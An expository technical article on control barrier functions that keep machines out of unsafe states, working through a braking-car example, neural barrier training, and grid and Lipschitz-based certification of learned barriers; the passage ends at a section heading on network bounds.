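# Certifying a learned control barrier function by sampling over a bounded region

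## Control barrier functions and why a learned one must be checked

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function used to keep a machine out of dangerous states. It assigns a number to every state, and a suitable controller can keep the machine within the set of states whose number is zero or more. Researchers have applied CBFs to cruise control, walking robots, quadrotors and satellites. They derived the early ones by hand, but many CBFs are now trained neural networks, and training doesn't prove that a network has the required property. One way to look for failures is to test the network at many sampled states in a bounded region. How much such a test establishes depends on the property, which is an inequality that must hold at every point of a continuous set.

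### States, inputs and invariant sets

The state of a system, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines its future. For a car driving straight at a wall two numbers are enough: the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v ≥ 0 towards it, in metres per second. The input u is the quantity the controller chooses from moment to moment, here the acceleration. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the car's dynamics are

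d' = −v, v' = u, with −2 ≤ u ≤ 2.

The limits on u mean that the brakes can remove at most 2 m/s of speed each second. Most of the CBF literature treats systems of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion at zero input and g describes how the input affects that motion. The car has this form, with f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1).

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the theory by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), defines safety as forward invariance. The set d ≥ 0 is not forward invariant for the car under any permitted controller, because a car one metre from the wall at 4 m/s is in the set but cannot brake hard enough to stay in it. The designer has to find a smaller set that leaves out the states from which a crash is already certain.

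### The barrier condition

Let h be a differentiable function of the state, and let the states with h(x) ≥ 0 be the set in question, chosen so that it contains no dangerous state. Along a trajectory h changes at a rate h' that depends on the state and on the input. The function h is a CBF if, at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input achieves

h' ≥ −κh(x)

for a fixed constant κ > 0. An equivalent statement uses the barrier margin m(x), the largest value of h' + κh(x) over the allowed inputs: the barrier condition holds at x when m(x) ≥ 0. The general theory permits any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of κh, but the linear choice is common.

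The central theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, applies to a CBF h whose gradient is nonzero wherever h = 0. If a controller always picks an input satisfying the inequality and is Lipschitz continuous in the state (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state), it makes the set h ≥ 0 forward invariant. On the edge of the set, where h = 0, the inequality becomes h' ≥ 0, so a trajectory cannot cross outwards. Further in, h may fall, but it stays at or above the decaying exponential h(0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero.

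For the car, the function h = d − v²/4 is a CBF, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Its rate of change is

h' = d' − (v/2)v' = −v − (v/2)u = −v(1 + u/2).

Under full braking, u = −2, the bracket vanishes and h stays constant. No allowed input makes h increase, so the margin is m(x) = κh(x), which is nonnegative wherever h is. The set h ≥ 0 also excludes every collision, because d ≥ v²/4 implies d ≥ 0.

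In this formula, v²/4 is the distance the car needs to stop, and h is the distance left over. Ames and colleagues describe a general way to construct such an h. For each state, h is the worst value that the safety measure reaches as the system follows an evasive manoeuvre from that state. Under mild conditions, this h is a CBF. A lane-keeping barrier in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) has the same form. It equals the room left in the lane minus the squared lateral speed divided by twice the greatest lateral acceleration.

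The term κh makes the condition practical to use. Invariance depends only on what happens where h = 0, a fact that goes back to Nagumo in the 1940s, but earlier barrier conditions required h' ≥ 0 throughout the set. For the car, h' ≥ 0 at any positive speed forces u = −2, so the car would have to brake as hard as it could even a kilometre from the wall. With κh on the right-hand side, the restriction tightens gradually as the spare distance shrinks.

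Bounded inputs make valid barriers hard to find. The 2016 paper begins with a familiar driving rule, a following distance of 1.8 seconds' travel, which corresponds to h = d − 1.8v. This function would be a valid barrier if the brakes were unlimited, but it is not valid with the car's limits. At 10 m/s and 18 metres, h is zero, yet full braking gives h' = −10 + 3.6 = −6.4, and the car needs 25 metres to stop. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) works through nearly the same system and finds that every candidate of this straight-line form fails somewhere, except the one that forbids all motion towards the wall. (A candidate is a function that nobody has yet shown to be a CBF.) A candidate's failure does not show that the system is unsafe, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points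 out for barrier certificates generally. Although the 1.8-second rule fails, the car can still stop safely from any state with d ≥ v²/4.

Digital controllers act in steps, and for a system that moves from x_k to x_(k+1) the condition takes another form. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual one: at every state of the set some allowed input achieves

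h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Invariance follows by induction, since each value of h is at least a nonnegative fraction of the previous one. A barrier that is valid in continuous time may not be valid in discrete time. Suppose a simulator advances the car in steps of length Δ by replacing d with d − vΔ and v with v + uΔ. Under full braking, h = d − v²/4 decreases by Δ² at every step, so at h = 0 no input satisfies the discrete condition. With steps of a tenth of a second, a simulated car that brakes fully from 4 m/s, starting at d = 4 metres, travels 4.2 metres before it stops.

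### The safety filter

A CBF is useful in a safety filter, a program that sits between another controller and the machine. The other controller, which may be a human driver or a learned policy, proposes an input u₀. At each time step, the filter finds the allowed u that minimises (u − u₀)² subject to h' + κh ≥ 0. For systems of the form f(x) + g(x)u, the constraint is linear in u, so this is a small quadratic program, which computers solve in milliseconds. Ames and colleagues (2016) mention controllers of this family running at 200 to 1,000 solutions per second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

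For the car, one can solve the problem by hand. The constraint becomes u ≤ 2κh/v − 2, so the filter outputs the lower of the proposed acceleration u₀ and this ceiling. Take κ = 1 and a driver at 4 m/s who wants to hold that speed (u₀ = 0). Ten metres from the wall, h is 6 and the ceiling is +1, so the filter changes nothing. At five metres, h is 1 and the ceiling is −1.5, so the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². At four metres, h is 0 and the ceiling is −2, so the filter applies full braking.

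Because h is nonnegative, the ceiling never drops below −2, so the filter always has a solution, which is what the barrier condition ensures in practice. At a bad state, meaning a state with h ≥ 0 where the condition fails, the optimisation problem has no solution. Programmers commonly guard against this by letting the filter violate the constraint at a heavy penalty. The software then keeps producing inputs, but the theorem no longer applies to them. Even with a valid barrier, the theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller, and the 2016 paper notes that its proof of continuity does not extend to a filter with input limits.

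### Why engineers turn to learning

The car's barrier could be written in one line because its braking distance has a formula. For most machines, the worst point of an evasive manoeuvre has no closed form. Simulating the manoeuvre is an alternative, but the filter also needs the gradient of h, and Ames and colleagues warn that this gradient becomes difficult to compute numerically as the number of state variables grows.

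Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the work. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The car again gives an easy case: d − h = (v/2)², so h can never exceed d, and h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. A solver can search for such identities, but only if the dynamics and the barrier are polynomials, and the user has to choose in advance which terms the barrier may contain. The search also involves products of unknowns (the coefficients of h times those of an auxiliary polynomial), so solvers have to alternate between the two groups, fixing one while optimising the other. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) add in their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, that the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. A third method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the largest set that a controller can keep invariant,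 usually on a grid over the state space. Its practical limit is about five state variables, according to So and colleagues.

A neural network is not restricted to polynomials, and a larger network can represent a more complicated set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason neural CBFs are popular. The case for learning a CBF is therefore strongest where the older methods fail, which is also where it is hardest to get an independent answer to check the network against.

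### How training works

Training starts from a sample of states. The designer labels some of them safe and some unsafe, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

- at each safe sample, max(0, −h(x)), a penalty if h is negative there;
- at each unsafe sample, max(0, h(x)), a penalty if h is positive there;
- at each sample where the barrier condition applies, max(0, −m(x)), a penalty equal to the shortfall in the barrier margin.

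The loss is a weighted sum of the averages of these penalties. Computing the third part requires the gradient of the network with respect to the state, so in continuous time the network needs smooth activation functions such as tanh. For a learned h on the moving car, with partial derivatives h_d and h_v, the margin is −v·h_d + 2|h_v| + κh.

The survey by Dawson and colleagues includes a worked example in which a satellite must stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from another. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, the sample contains 100,000 states, and the two labelling terms have a hundred times the weight of the third. The third term replaces the margin with the amount by which the filter would have to relax its constraint at each sample. Recent work follows the same pattern. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) requires h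 ≥ 1 on safe samples and h ≤ −1 on unsafe ones, to leave a buffer, and applies the discrete-time condition to pairs of successive states. *Learning to Nudge* (2026) uses much the same method for a robot working among densely packed objects.

Choosing which states to label safe is difficult. The loss needs the safe term because a function that is negative everywhere would otherwise incur no penalty, yet certify nothing. But the term requires the designer to know which states are safe, which is close to what training is supposed to find. If every state with d > 0 is labelled safe, the label covers the car at one metre and 4 m/s, which is bound to crash, and no valid CBF can satisfy it. So et al. show that when too many states are labelled safe, the network violates the barrier condition and its claimed safe set (the states where it has h ≥ 0) becomes larger than any controller can keep the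 system inside. They instead train the network on the worst future outcome under a known policy. This quantity is itself a CBF, but the network only approximates it.

### What zero loss leaves open

Suppose the labels are right and training drives the loss to exactly zero. Every penalty at every sample is then zero, and the loss contains no information about any other state. A modified barrier for the car makes the gap concrete. Take samples at whole-metre distances, with as many speeds as one likes, and let the candidate be

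h̃ = d − v²/4 + ½ sin²(πd).

The added ripple and its slope are both zero at every whole number d, so the candidate has the same value and gradient as the exact barrier at all the samples, and the same loss of zero. At d = 4.25 and v = 4.2, the candidate is 0.09, which places the state in the claimed safe set, but the car needs 4.41 metres to stop and has only 4.25. Even under full braking, h̃ falls at a rate of about 6.6, while the barrier condition with κ = 1 allows a rate of at most 0.09.

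Denser sampling alone does not fix this. Samples every centimetre would expose this ripple, but they would miss a ripple half a centimetre high with equally steep slopes, and the margin depends on slopes. For any finite set of samples, including random ones, one can construct a similar ripple that the samples miss. Excluding such ripples requires a limit on how quickly the margin can change between samples, which the ordinary loss does not impose.

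Even without an adversarially chosen function, training leaves points where a learned barrier violates its conditions. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained networks that combine a barrier with a guarantee of reaching a goal, then plotted the decrease condition over two-dimensional slices of the state space. The condition held at most points and failed by small amounts on a sparse subset. They argued that such small, scattered violations should cause only temporary overshoots, but conceded that good performance in simulation does not replace rigorous verification. According to the 2022 survey, zero loss on the sample is statistical evidence of validity but not a guarantee.

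There are exceptions, which change what the loss measures. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) bounds the network's output over whole sets of states and penalises the worst bound, so that a loss of zero is a proof. The method covers systems without a control input. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) obtains a similar result, with a controller, for networks built to be monotone. If a network has learned from isolated points, the proof has to come afterwards, from a formal verifier or a further argument about the states between the samples. Vertovec and colleagues identify that step as the main computational bottleneck for neural CBFs, and the computation required depends on the size of the network and the number of state variables.

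## What has to hold, and in which region

Any check of a candidate comes down to conditions that a program can evaluate at one state at a time. There are three:

- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- h(x) ≥ 0 at every state from which the machine must be able to start;
- m(x) ≥ 0 at every state of the claimed safe set.

The first and third conditions make h a valid CBF. The second rules out a function that is negative everywhere, which would pass the other two. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) state all three for discrete-time systems in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. In their example, the state is a point in the plane, and the unsafe states are a disc of radius 0.4 around the origin and everything at a distance of 2.8 or more. The required starting states form a ring between radii 1.2 and 2. The gaps between these sets allow h to exclude states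 that are not yet unsafe but can no longer avoid becoming so. For the car, one might require every start to be at least five metres from the wall and at no more than 4 m/s. The smallest value of d − v²/4 among those states is 1, so the exact barrier meets the second condition.

The first two tests involve only the network's output, and a designer can sometimes guarantee the first in advance. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, start from a given safety measure that is nonnegative only at allowed states. The learned part of their barrier is this measure minus the square of nn(x) − nn(x_e), where nn is a network and x_e is a state the designer knows to be safe. For any network weights, this difference never exceeds the safety measure, and the two are equal at x_e, so the claimed safe set is not empty. The car's exact barrier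 has this form, with d as the measure, v/2 as the network's output, and any state at standstill as x_e.

### The margin in closed form

The third test is harder, because m(x) is a maximum over inputs. For a system x' = f(x) + g(x)u with a separate lower and upper limit on each input, the maximum has a formula. Write ∇h for the vector of partial derivatives of h, and let q_j = ∇h·g_j, where g_j is the column of g that belongs to input j. Then

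h' = ∇h·f + q_1u_1 + q_2u_2 + …

Each input appears in its own term, so one can choose the inputs independently. If q_j is positive, the best u_j is its upper limit, and if q_j is negative, its lower limit. The best input is therefore always a corner of the box of allowed inputs. With c_j for the midpoint of the range of u_j and w_j for half its width, the barrier margin is

m(x) = ∇h·f + Σ_j (c_j q_j + w_j |q_j|) + κh.

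*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) proves this formula with the opposite sign convention. For the car, c = 0, w = 2 and q = h_v, so the formula becomes the expression used in training, −v·h_d + 2|h_v| + κh. Checking whether a suitable input exists therefore takes only one gradient and a short sum.

Other input limits need small changes. If the limit applies to the length of the input vector, the sum becomes that limit times the length of q, as Liu also shows. If the inputs fill a polytope (a solid with flat faces), the best input is still at a corner, and the program can try every corner. Liu and colleagues do this for a quadcopter balancing a pendulum. Its four rotors each take a command between 0 and 1, so the set of allowed thrust and torque combinations has 16 corners.

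Requiring m(x) > 0 instead of m(x) ≥ 0 ensures the continuous controller that the invariance theorem needs. According to *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026), the filter is continuous if, at every state in the set, some input strictly satisfies both the barrier inequality and the input limits. A positive margin ensures that such an input exists. The car's exact barrier fails this stricter test on the boundary of its set, where only full braking satisfies the barrier inequality. A barrier designed for weaker brakes, h = d − v²/3, has m = v/3 + κh, which is positive throughout its set except where the car is stopped against the wall.

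### Keeping the claimed safe set inside the region

A program can sample states only from a bounded set, the operating region. For the car, this could be distances from 0 to 10 metres and speeds from 0 to 4 m/s. Suppose a network has learned the exact barrier on this rectangle but outputs d − 4 at speeds above 4 m/s, where it had no training data. No state in the rectangle fails a test. If the car is 8.25 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, with κ = 3, then h is 4.25 and the filter permits full acceleration. After half a second of full acceleration, the car is 6 metres from the wall at 5 m/s. At that point h is still positive, at 2, but the car needs 6.25 metres to stop.

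The car left the region while it was still in the claimed safe set, and the check had covered no states outside the region. If the claimed safe set lies inside the region, a trajectory cannot leave the region without first leaving the set, which the barrier condition prevents. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) contains the same short proof for Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a rest point. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) adds the corresponding test on the region's boundary. For a barrier, the test is that h < 0 on every face of the region.

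Designers can enforce this requirement when they construct h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) samples a ring around the region that has data and forces h to be negative there. In *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) build h from linear pieces on a mesh and try to make it negative at every outer corner of the mesh. If they can't, they refine the mesh and try again.

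The car's barrier fails the face test at v = 4, the only face through which a car in the claimed safe set can leave the box. On that face h = d − 4, which is positive for any car more than four metres from the wall. The barrier is also positive on the face d = 10, but a car moving towards the wall cannot cross that face outwards. At d = 0 the claimed safe set contains only a stationary car, and braking does not make it reverse. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) uses the same distinction and counts only those points on the faces where the motion points out of the box.

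A second constraint closes it. Let h₂ = 4 − v, so that h₂' = −u and the condition h₂' ≥ −κh₂ becomes

u ≤ κ(4 − v).

The permitted acceleration shrinks to zero as the car approaches 4 m/s. In the example above, the car could hold its speed but not increase it. Full braking satisfies both constraints at every state where h and h₂ are nonnegative, so the filter always has a solution there, and the states with d ≥ v²/4 and v ≤ 4 form an invariant set inside the rectangle. Extending the region to 6.4 m/s would also have worked, because d ≥ v²/4 keeps the speed below that limit within ten metres of the wall. The designer would then have to retest the learned function by sampling the larger region.

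In discrete time the face test is not enough, because a state can jump over a face and land in a separate part of the claimed safe set outside the checked region. Mulagaleti and Del Prete require the checked region to contain the whole claimed safe set. For Lyapunov functions, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) instead uses the part of the set inside a box and requires the next state to stay in the box.

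With two constraints, computing each margin separately is not enough, because one input has to satisfy both. Suppose a traffic rule also requires the car to move at 1 m/s or faster, so h₃ = v − 1. At a distance of a quarter of a metre and a speed of 1 m/s, both h and h₃ are zero. The wall constraint allows only u = −2, while the speed constraint requires u ≥ 0, so no input works even though each margin is nonnegative. Liu tests such pairs jointly with Farkas' lemma, a result on systems of linear inequalities. A common input exists exactly when, for every weighted average of h' + κh and h₃' + κh₃, some allowed input makes that average nonnegative. Here the average with weights two-thirds and one-third equals −2/3 for every input, which proves that no common input exists.

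### Checking the boundary or the whole set

Invariance depends only on the edge of the set, so one could check just the states with h = 0, testing whether some input at each state gives h' ≥ 0. Liu and colleagues train and test their quadcopter barrier this way. The search covers a surface with one dimension fewer than the set, and the test does not involve κ.

The boundary test reveals little about the filter at other states. Suppose that the test holds strictly (some input gives h' > 0 wherever h = 0) and that the claimed safe set is closed and bounded. By continuity, some input then keeps h from falling throughout a band 0 ≤ h ≤ δ, and Liu uses a solver to find such a band. Further in, h is at least δ, so if the best available h' is never below −M, any κ of at least M/δ satisfies the barrier condition on the whole set. The boundary test therefore guarantees that some κ works, but perhaps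 only a large one, which makes the filter intervene late and abruptly. Checking the whole set tests the κ that the filter will actually use.

If a controller acts only at the boundary, the system can cross it between two readings of the state. Liu and colleagues saw this in simulation, so they made the filter act whenever the next step would otherwise cross the boundary. They note that enforcing the condition over the whole set is stricter but produces a smooth control signal.

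The boundary test also assumes that the gradient of h is nonzero wherever h = 0, as does the version of Nagumo's theorem in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024). For example, a car with no brakes is rolling toward a wall at 1 m/s, and h = d³, where d is its distance from the wall. The gradient of h is zero at the wall, and so is h' = −3d², so the candidate passes the boundary test even though the car hits the wall. The whole-set condition, −3d² ≥ −κd³, fails at every positive distance below 3/κ. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows that a condition over the system's entire domain makes such assumptions about the gradient unnecessary.

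The check can also cover states outside the claimed safe set, where h < 0. Mulagaleti and Del Prete prove that if a strict form of the discrete condition holds there too, some sequence of inputs brings the system from any checked state back towards the set. This gives the system a way to recover after a disturbance. The extended check is harder for the candidate to pass, because it may fail at states that a safe trajectory never visits.

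### Drawing samples from a set that a network defines

Unsafe states and required starting states are usually given as simple shapes, which are easy to sample. The claimed safe set, where h ≥ 0, has no such description. A program can evaluate h at a given state but has no list of the states in the set.

Rejection sampling draws states uniformly from the operating region and discards those with h < 0. The remaining states are uniformly distributed over the part of the claimed safe set inside the region. For the car's rectangle, about 87 per cent of the states remain. In higher dimensions the proportion can be far smaller. Liu and colleagues drew 2.5 million states from the ten-dimensional domain of their quadcopter problem and estimated that the learned sets filled between 0.006 and 0.019 per cent of it, so only about 140 to 480 states remained. Collecting 10,000 states from sets of that size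 would take between 50 and 175 million draws.

Rejection sampling cannot produce boundary states, because the surface h = 0 has zero volume and so a uniform draw lands on it with probability zero. One remedy is to accept states in a thin band |h| ≤ ε, as *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does to select training samples near the boundary. The band is wider where h is flatter, so samples from it over-represent those parts of the boundary.

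Liu and colleagues instead draw a state inside the set, draw a second state near it, and keep the point where the line between them crosses the boundary. The number of evaluations this method needs depends on how sharply the boundary curves and on the permitted error, but not on the number of state variables. The samples are guaranteed to be nearly uniform only if that curvature stays below a bound, which they assumed without measuring. When searching for counterexamples, they also move states along the boundary and use gradient descent on |h| to bring them approximately back onto it. Kranzlmüller and colleagues cover the boundary with small sets and bound the derivative over each one instead of sampling the boundary.

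### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). Such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, and its gradient is undefined where the pieces meet, because some neuron's input z is zero there. These boundaries have zero volume, so random samples miss them.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which missing them is fatal. The system is

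x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u, and the candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose claimed safe set is a diamond. Wherever the gradient exists, the input affects h, so a large enough u of the right sign satisfies the barrier condition, and every random sample passes. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the piece on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the piece on the left requires u ≥ 5. The candidate is the minimum of four linear functions, and at the corner two of them conflict, just as the wall and the minimum speed did for the car.

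The unsafe states extend beyond the corner. Inside the diamond, x₂ grows whenever it exceeds 1/5, whatever the input, and the state eventually leaves. By symmetry, the state also leaves when x₂ is below −1/5. These two regions make up 64 per cent of the diamond's area. A candidate can therefore satisfy the barrier condition everywhere except on a set of zero volume, even though most of its claimed safe set is unsafe.

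Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition that covers kinks. At each boundary state, the controller's input must keep the state moving within at least one of the adjoining linear pieces and keep h from falling on that piece. To apply this condition, a program has to find the kinks from the network's weights. The alternative is to use a smooth activation such as tanh, which rounds the corners. With finite input limits, the bad states around a rounded corner fill a strip of positive width, which random samples can hit, but the strip gets narrower as the corner gets sharper.

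## Checking a grid of points with a Lipschitz bound

Tests at grid points, like a training loss, leave the states in between unchecked. A Lipschitz constant lets us extend the test results to those states. The barrier margin m has Lipschitz constant L on a region if |m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in it. If the margin is well above zero at a grid point, it stays nonnegative for some distance around that point. With enough grid points, these neighbourhoods cover the region. Samari and colleagues treat guarantees of this type as one of three main classes in data-driven verification.

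### From grid points to every state

Choose finitely many points so that every state in the region lies within a distance r of at least one of them. The smallest r for which this is true is the covering radius. Suppose that m(x_i) ≥ Lr at every point x_i. Any state x has some x_i within r, so

m(x) ≥ m(x_i) − L‖x − x_i‖ ≥ Lr − Lr = 0.

The barrier condition therefore holds at every state in the region, tested or not, and the conclusion involves no probability. The other two conditions follow in the same way from L_h, the Lipschitz constant of the candidate h. If h < −L_h r at points that cover the unsafe states, then h is negative at every unsafe state. If h ≥ L_h r at points that cover the required starting states, then h is nonnegative at every required starting state.

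The test at a grid point has three possible outcomes. If the margin is at least Lr, the condition holds at every state within r of the point. If the margin is negative and h ≥ 0, the point is a counterexample and the candidate fails. If the margin is between 0 and Lr, the test doesn't show whether the condition holds nearby, so the program has to add points there.

The simplest way to place the points is to cut the region into cubes of side s and put one point at the centre of each. In n dimensions the states farthest from a centre are the cube's corners, at a distance of (s/2)√n. A spacing of

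s = 2r/√n

therefore gives covering radius r. A box with sides ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n needs ℓ₁/s points along the first side, ℓ₂/s along the second and so on, each rounded up, and the total is the product of these numbers.

### The car with a cautious candidate

No grid can certify the car's exact barrier, h = d − v²/4, because its margin is κh, which is zero all along the boundary of the set. The barrier for weaker brakes, h = d − v²/3, has some margin to spare. With κ = 1,

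m = v/3 + h = d + v/3 − v²/3.

The region in this example has d between 0 and 10 metres and v between 1 and 4 m/s. On the claimed safe set, h ≥ 0 and v ≥ 1, so m is at least 1/3. Because the region is a box, the maximum length of the gradient of m over it is a valid L. The partial derivatives of m are 1 and (1 − 2v)/3. The second is largest in magnitude at v = 4, where it equals −7/3, so L = √(1 + 49/9), or about 2.54.

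Some states at the edge of the claimed safe set have their nearest grid point just outside it, where the margin can be below 1/3. A grid point within r of a state in the set is guaranteed a margin of only 1/3 − Lr. The test requires a margin of at least Lr, so 2Lr can be at most 1/3, and r at most 0.066. If every state's nearest grid point were in the set, Lr could be 1/3 and r could be 0.13. With r = 0.066, the grid spacing is 0.093, and 108 × 33 = 3,564 points cover the region.

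The program only needs to test points within r of the claimed safe set. Using only L_h (about 2.85), it can rule out the points where h < −2.85r. It still tests some points farther than r from the set, where the margin is even lower, so the grid has to grow to about 4,000 points.

The extra margin comes from a smaller claimed safe set. At 4 m/s, the cautious candidate requires a distance of 5.33 metres, compared with 4 metres for the exact barrier. If the car must be able to start from 5 metres at that speed, the cautious candidate fails the second condition because h = −1/3 at that point. Rescaling does not help either, because multiplying h by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves r unchanged.

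The region starts at 1 m/s because no finite grid can certify the corner at d = v = 0. The margin is zero there and, near the corner, rises by at most 1.06 per unit of distance. A grid point within r of the corner therefore has a margin of at most 1.06r, but the test requires 2.54r. Refining the grid shrinks both numbers in proportion, so the test still fails. Using a Lipschitz constant computed only for states near the corner doesn't fix this, because that constant is still slightly too large. A grid that starts at 0.1 m/s is possible, but the smallest margin falls to 1/30 and the number of grid points rises to about 450,000.

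The designer can handle speeds below 1 m/s separately with a formula. Full braking stops the car within a distance of v²/4, and every state in the claimed safe set has at least v²/3 available. Many systems have a state, typically one of rest, where the margin of any valid barrier shrinks to zero. Near that state, the designer needs another argument in place of the grid check.

### How the count grows with dimension

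The number of state variables, n, affects the number of grid points in two ways. The spacing shrinks by the factor 1/√n, and the points per side are multiplied together once for each dimension. With the car's smallest margin of 1/3 and its L of 2.54, r stays at 0.066. For a cube of side 10, the grid then has 108² = 11,664 points in two dimensions. In six dimensions it needs 187 points along each side, or about 4 × 10¹³ in total, and a computer that evaluates a million margins per second would take sixteen months to check them.

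For the same reason, halving r multiplies the number of points by 4 in the plane and by 64 in six dimensions. A bound on L that is twice too large has the same effect. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, by Robey, Hu and colleagues, gives the growth as the region's diameter divided by r, raised to the power n. The paper suggests covering only the part of the state space that an expert's trajectories visit, which reduces the diameter but doesn't change the exponent.

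### A coarser grid away from the boundary

A uniform grid tests more points than necessary because the smallest margin in the region determines the spacing everywhere. When the car drives at 1 m/s with h = 6, its margin is 6.33. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant of 2.54 gives a radius of about 2.5, so one test at that state shows that the condition holds for every state within that distance. This radius is nearly forty times the 0.066 used by the uniform grid.

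Mulagaleti and Del Prete turn this observation into a scheme for discrete-time systems. (They credit Tan and Dimarogonas with an iteratively refined grid for continuous time in 2022.) They fix a controller, so that the next state is a function F(x) of the present one, with Lipschitz constant L_F. At every sample the program tests the discrete-time barrier condition with an amount δ to spare:

h(F(x_i)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_i) + δ.

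From these tests they want to conclude that

h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − γ̄)h(x)

at every state of the set, where γ̄ is at least γ. The conclusion is weaker than the tests in two ways: it drops δ, and it allows h to fall faster. Moving from a sample x_i to a state x within r can lower the left side by at most L_h L_F r and raise the right side by at most (1 − γ̄)L_h r. The tests leave a reserve of δ + (γ̄ − γ)h(x_i) to absorb both changes. In a layer of states where h is at least c, the samples therefore suffice if

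r ≤ [δ + (γ̄ − γ)c] / [L_h L_F + (1 − γ̄)L_h].

The permitted radius grows with c, so the grid can be coarser towards the interior. In one step, h can fall further from a state deep in the set than from one near the boundary and still satisfy the weaker condition. Setting γ̄ = 1 permits the widest spacing but certifies only that the system stays in the set. Setting γ̄ = γ certifies the original rate, but c then drops out of the formula, so every layer needs the same spacing.

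The test can succeed only if the reserve δ is at most γH, where H is the largest value of h, because at the state where h = H the next value of h is at most H. A positive δ also lets the program leave out the thin shell next to h = 0, where the samples would have to be densest, because Mulagaleti and Del Prete prove that a slightly smaller set, where h exceeds a small positive threshold, is itself invariant.

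Their experiment uses a system with two state variables and one input,

x₁' = x₂ + cos x₁, x₂' = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + sin x₁ + u, with −2 ≤ u ≤ 2,

simulated in steps of a tenth of a second. The barrier is a network with two layers of ten tanh units, and a second small network determines the controller. They trained both on 20,000 samples, with a stricter rate (γ = 0.01) than the γ = 0.2 they used in the check. For the check they took L_h = 1.6854, L_F = 1.4325 and δ = 0.01. With γ̄ = 0.4, the formula gives a radius of 0.0034 at the outer edge and 0.032 in a layer that begins at h = 0.5, about half the largest value of h. In the plane, that difference means almost ninety times fewer points per unit of area.

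The table compares a grid that treats the whole set as one layer with a grid in many layers.

| γ̄ | Points, one layer | Layers | Points, layered | Run time, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

The layers reduce the number of points tested by a factor of ten in the first row and eighteen in the last. The run times, measured on a laptop with a graphics processor, rise with the number of layers. Mulagaleti and Del Prete attribute this to the rejection sampling that fills each layer. They give no run time for the single-layer grid, so they demonstrate a saving in points but not in time. They chose the layers with a recursion derived from the same inequalities. Layers that divide the range of h evenly also saved points, but fewer.

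Layering does not remove the exponential growth with dimension, because the outermost layer still needs the finest spacing. The grid version's conclusion is certain if L_h and L_F are true upper bounds. The paper also has a version with random samples, whose conclusion holds only with a stated confidence.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

For the cautious car candidate, L took one line of calculus. For a trained network in continuous time, the designer has to assemble it from several parts. Write F for the velocity of the state under a fixed input, f(x) + g(x)u. If h' + κh has Lipschitz constant L for every fixed input, then so does its maximum over inputs, which is the margin. Let B be a bound on the length of F, L_F its Lipschitz constant, and L_∇ the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of h. The product rule then gives

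L ≤ B·L_∇ + L_h·L_F + κL_h.

This bound is safe but can be far too large, because it assumes that every worst case occurs at the same state and in the same direction. For the cautious car candidate, B is 4.47, L_∇ is 2/3, L_h is 2.85 and L_F is 1, so the formula gives 8.7 instead of 2.54. With 8.7, the car's grid would need about 41,000 points instead of 3,600. In six dimensions, the same overestimate would multiply the number of points by about 1,600.

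In discrete time, the condition compares values of h at two successive states, so it does not involve the gradient of h. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives the corresponding margin for a system with a neural controller. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, one of its barrier conditions must hold at each grid point with a margin of τ·L_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)), where L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the barrier, the dynamics and the controller. L_π appears because a small change in state also changes the control input, and both changes affect the next state.

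#### Bounds on a network

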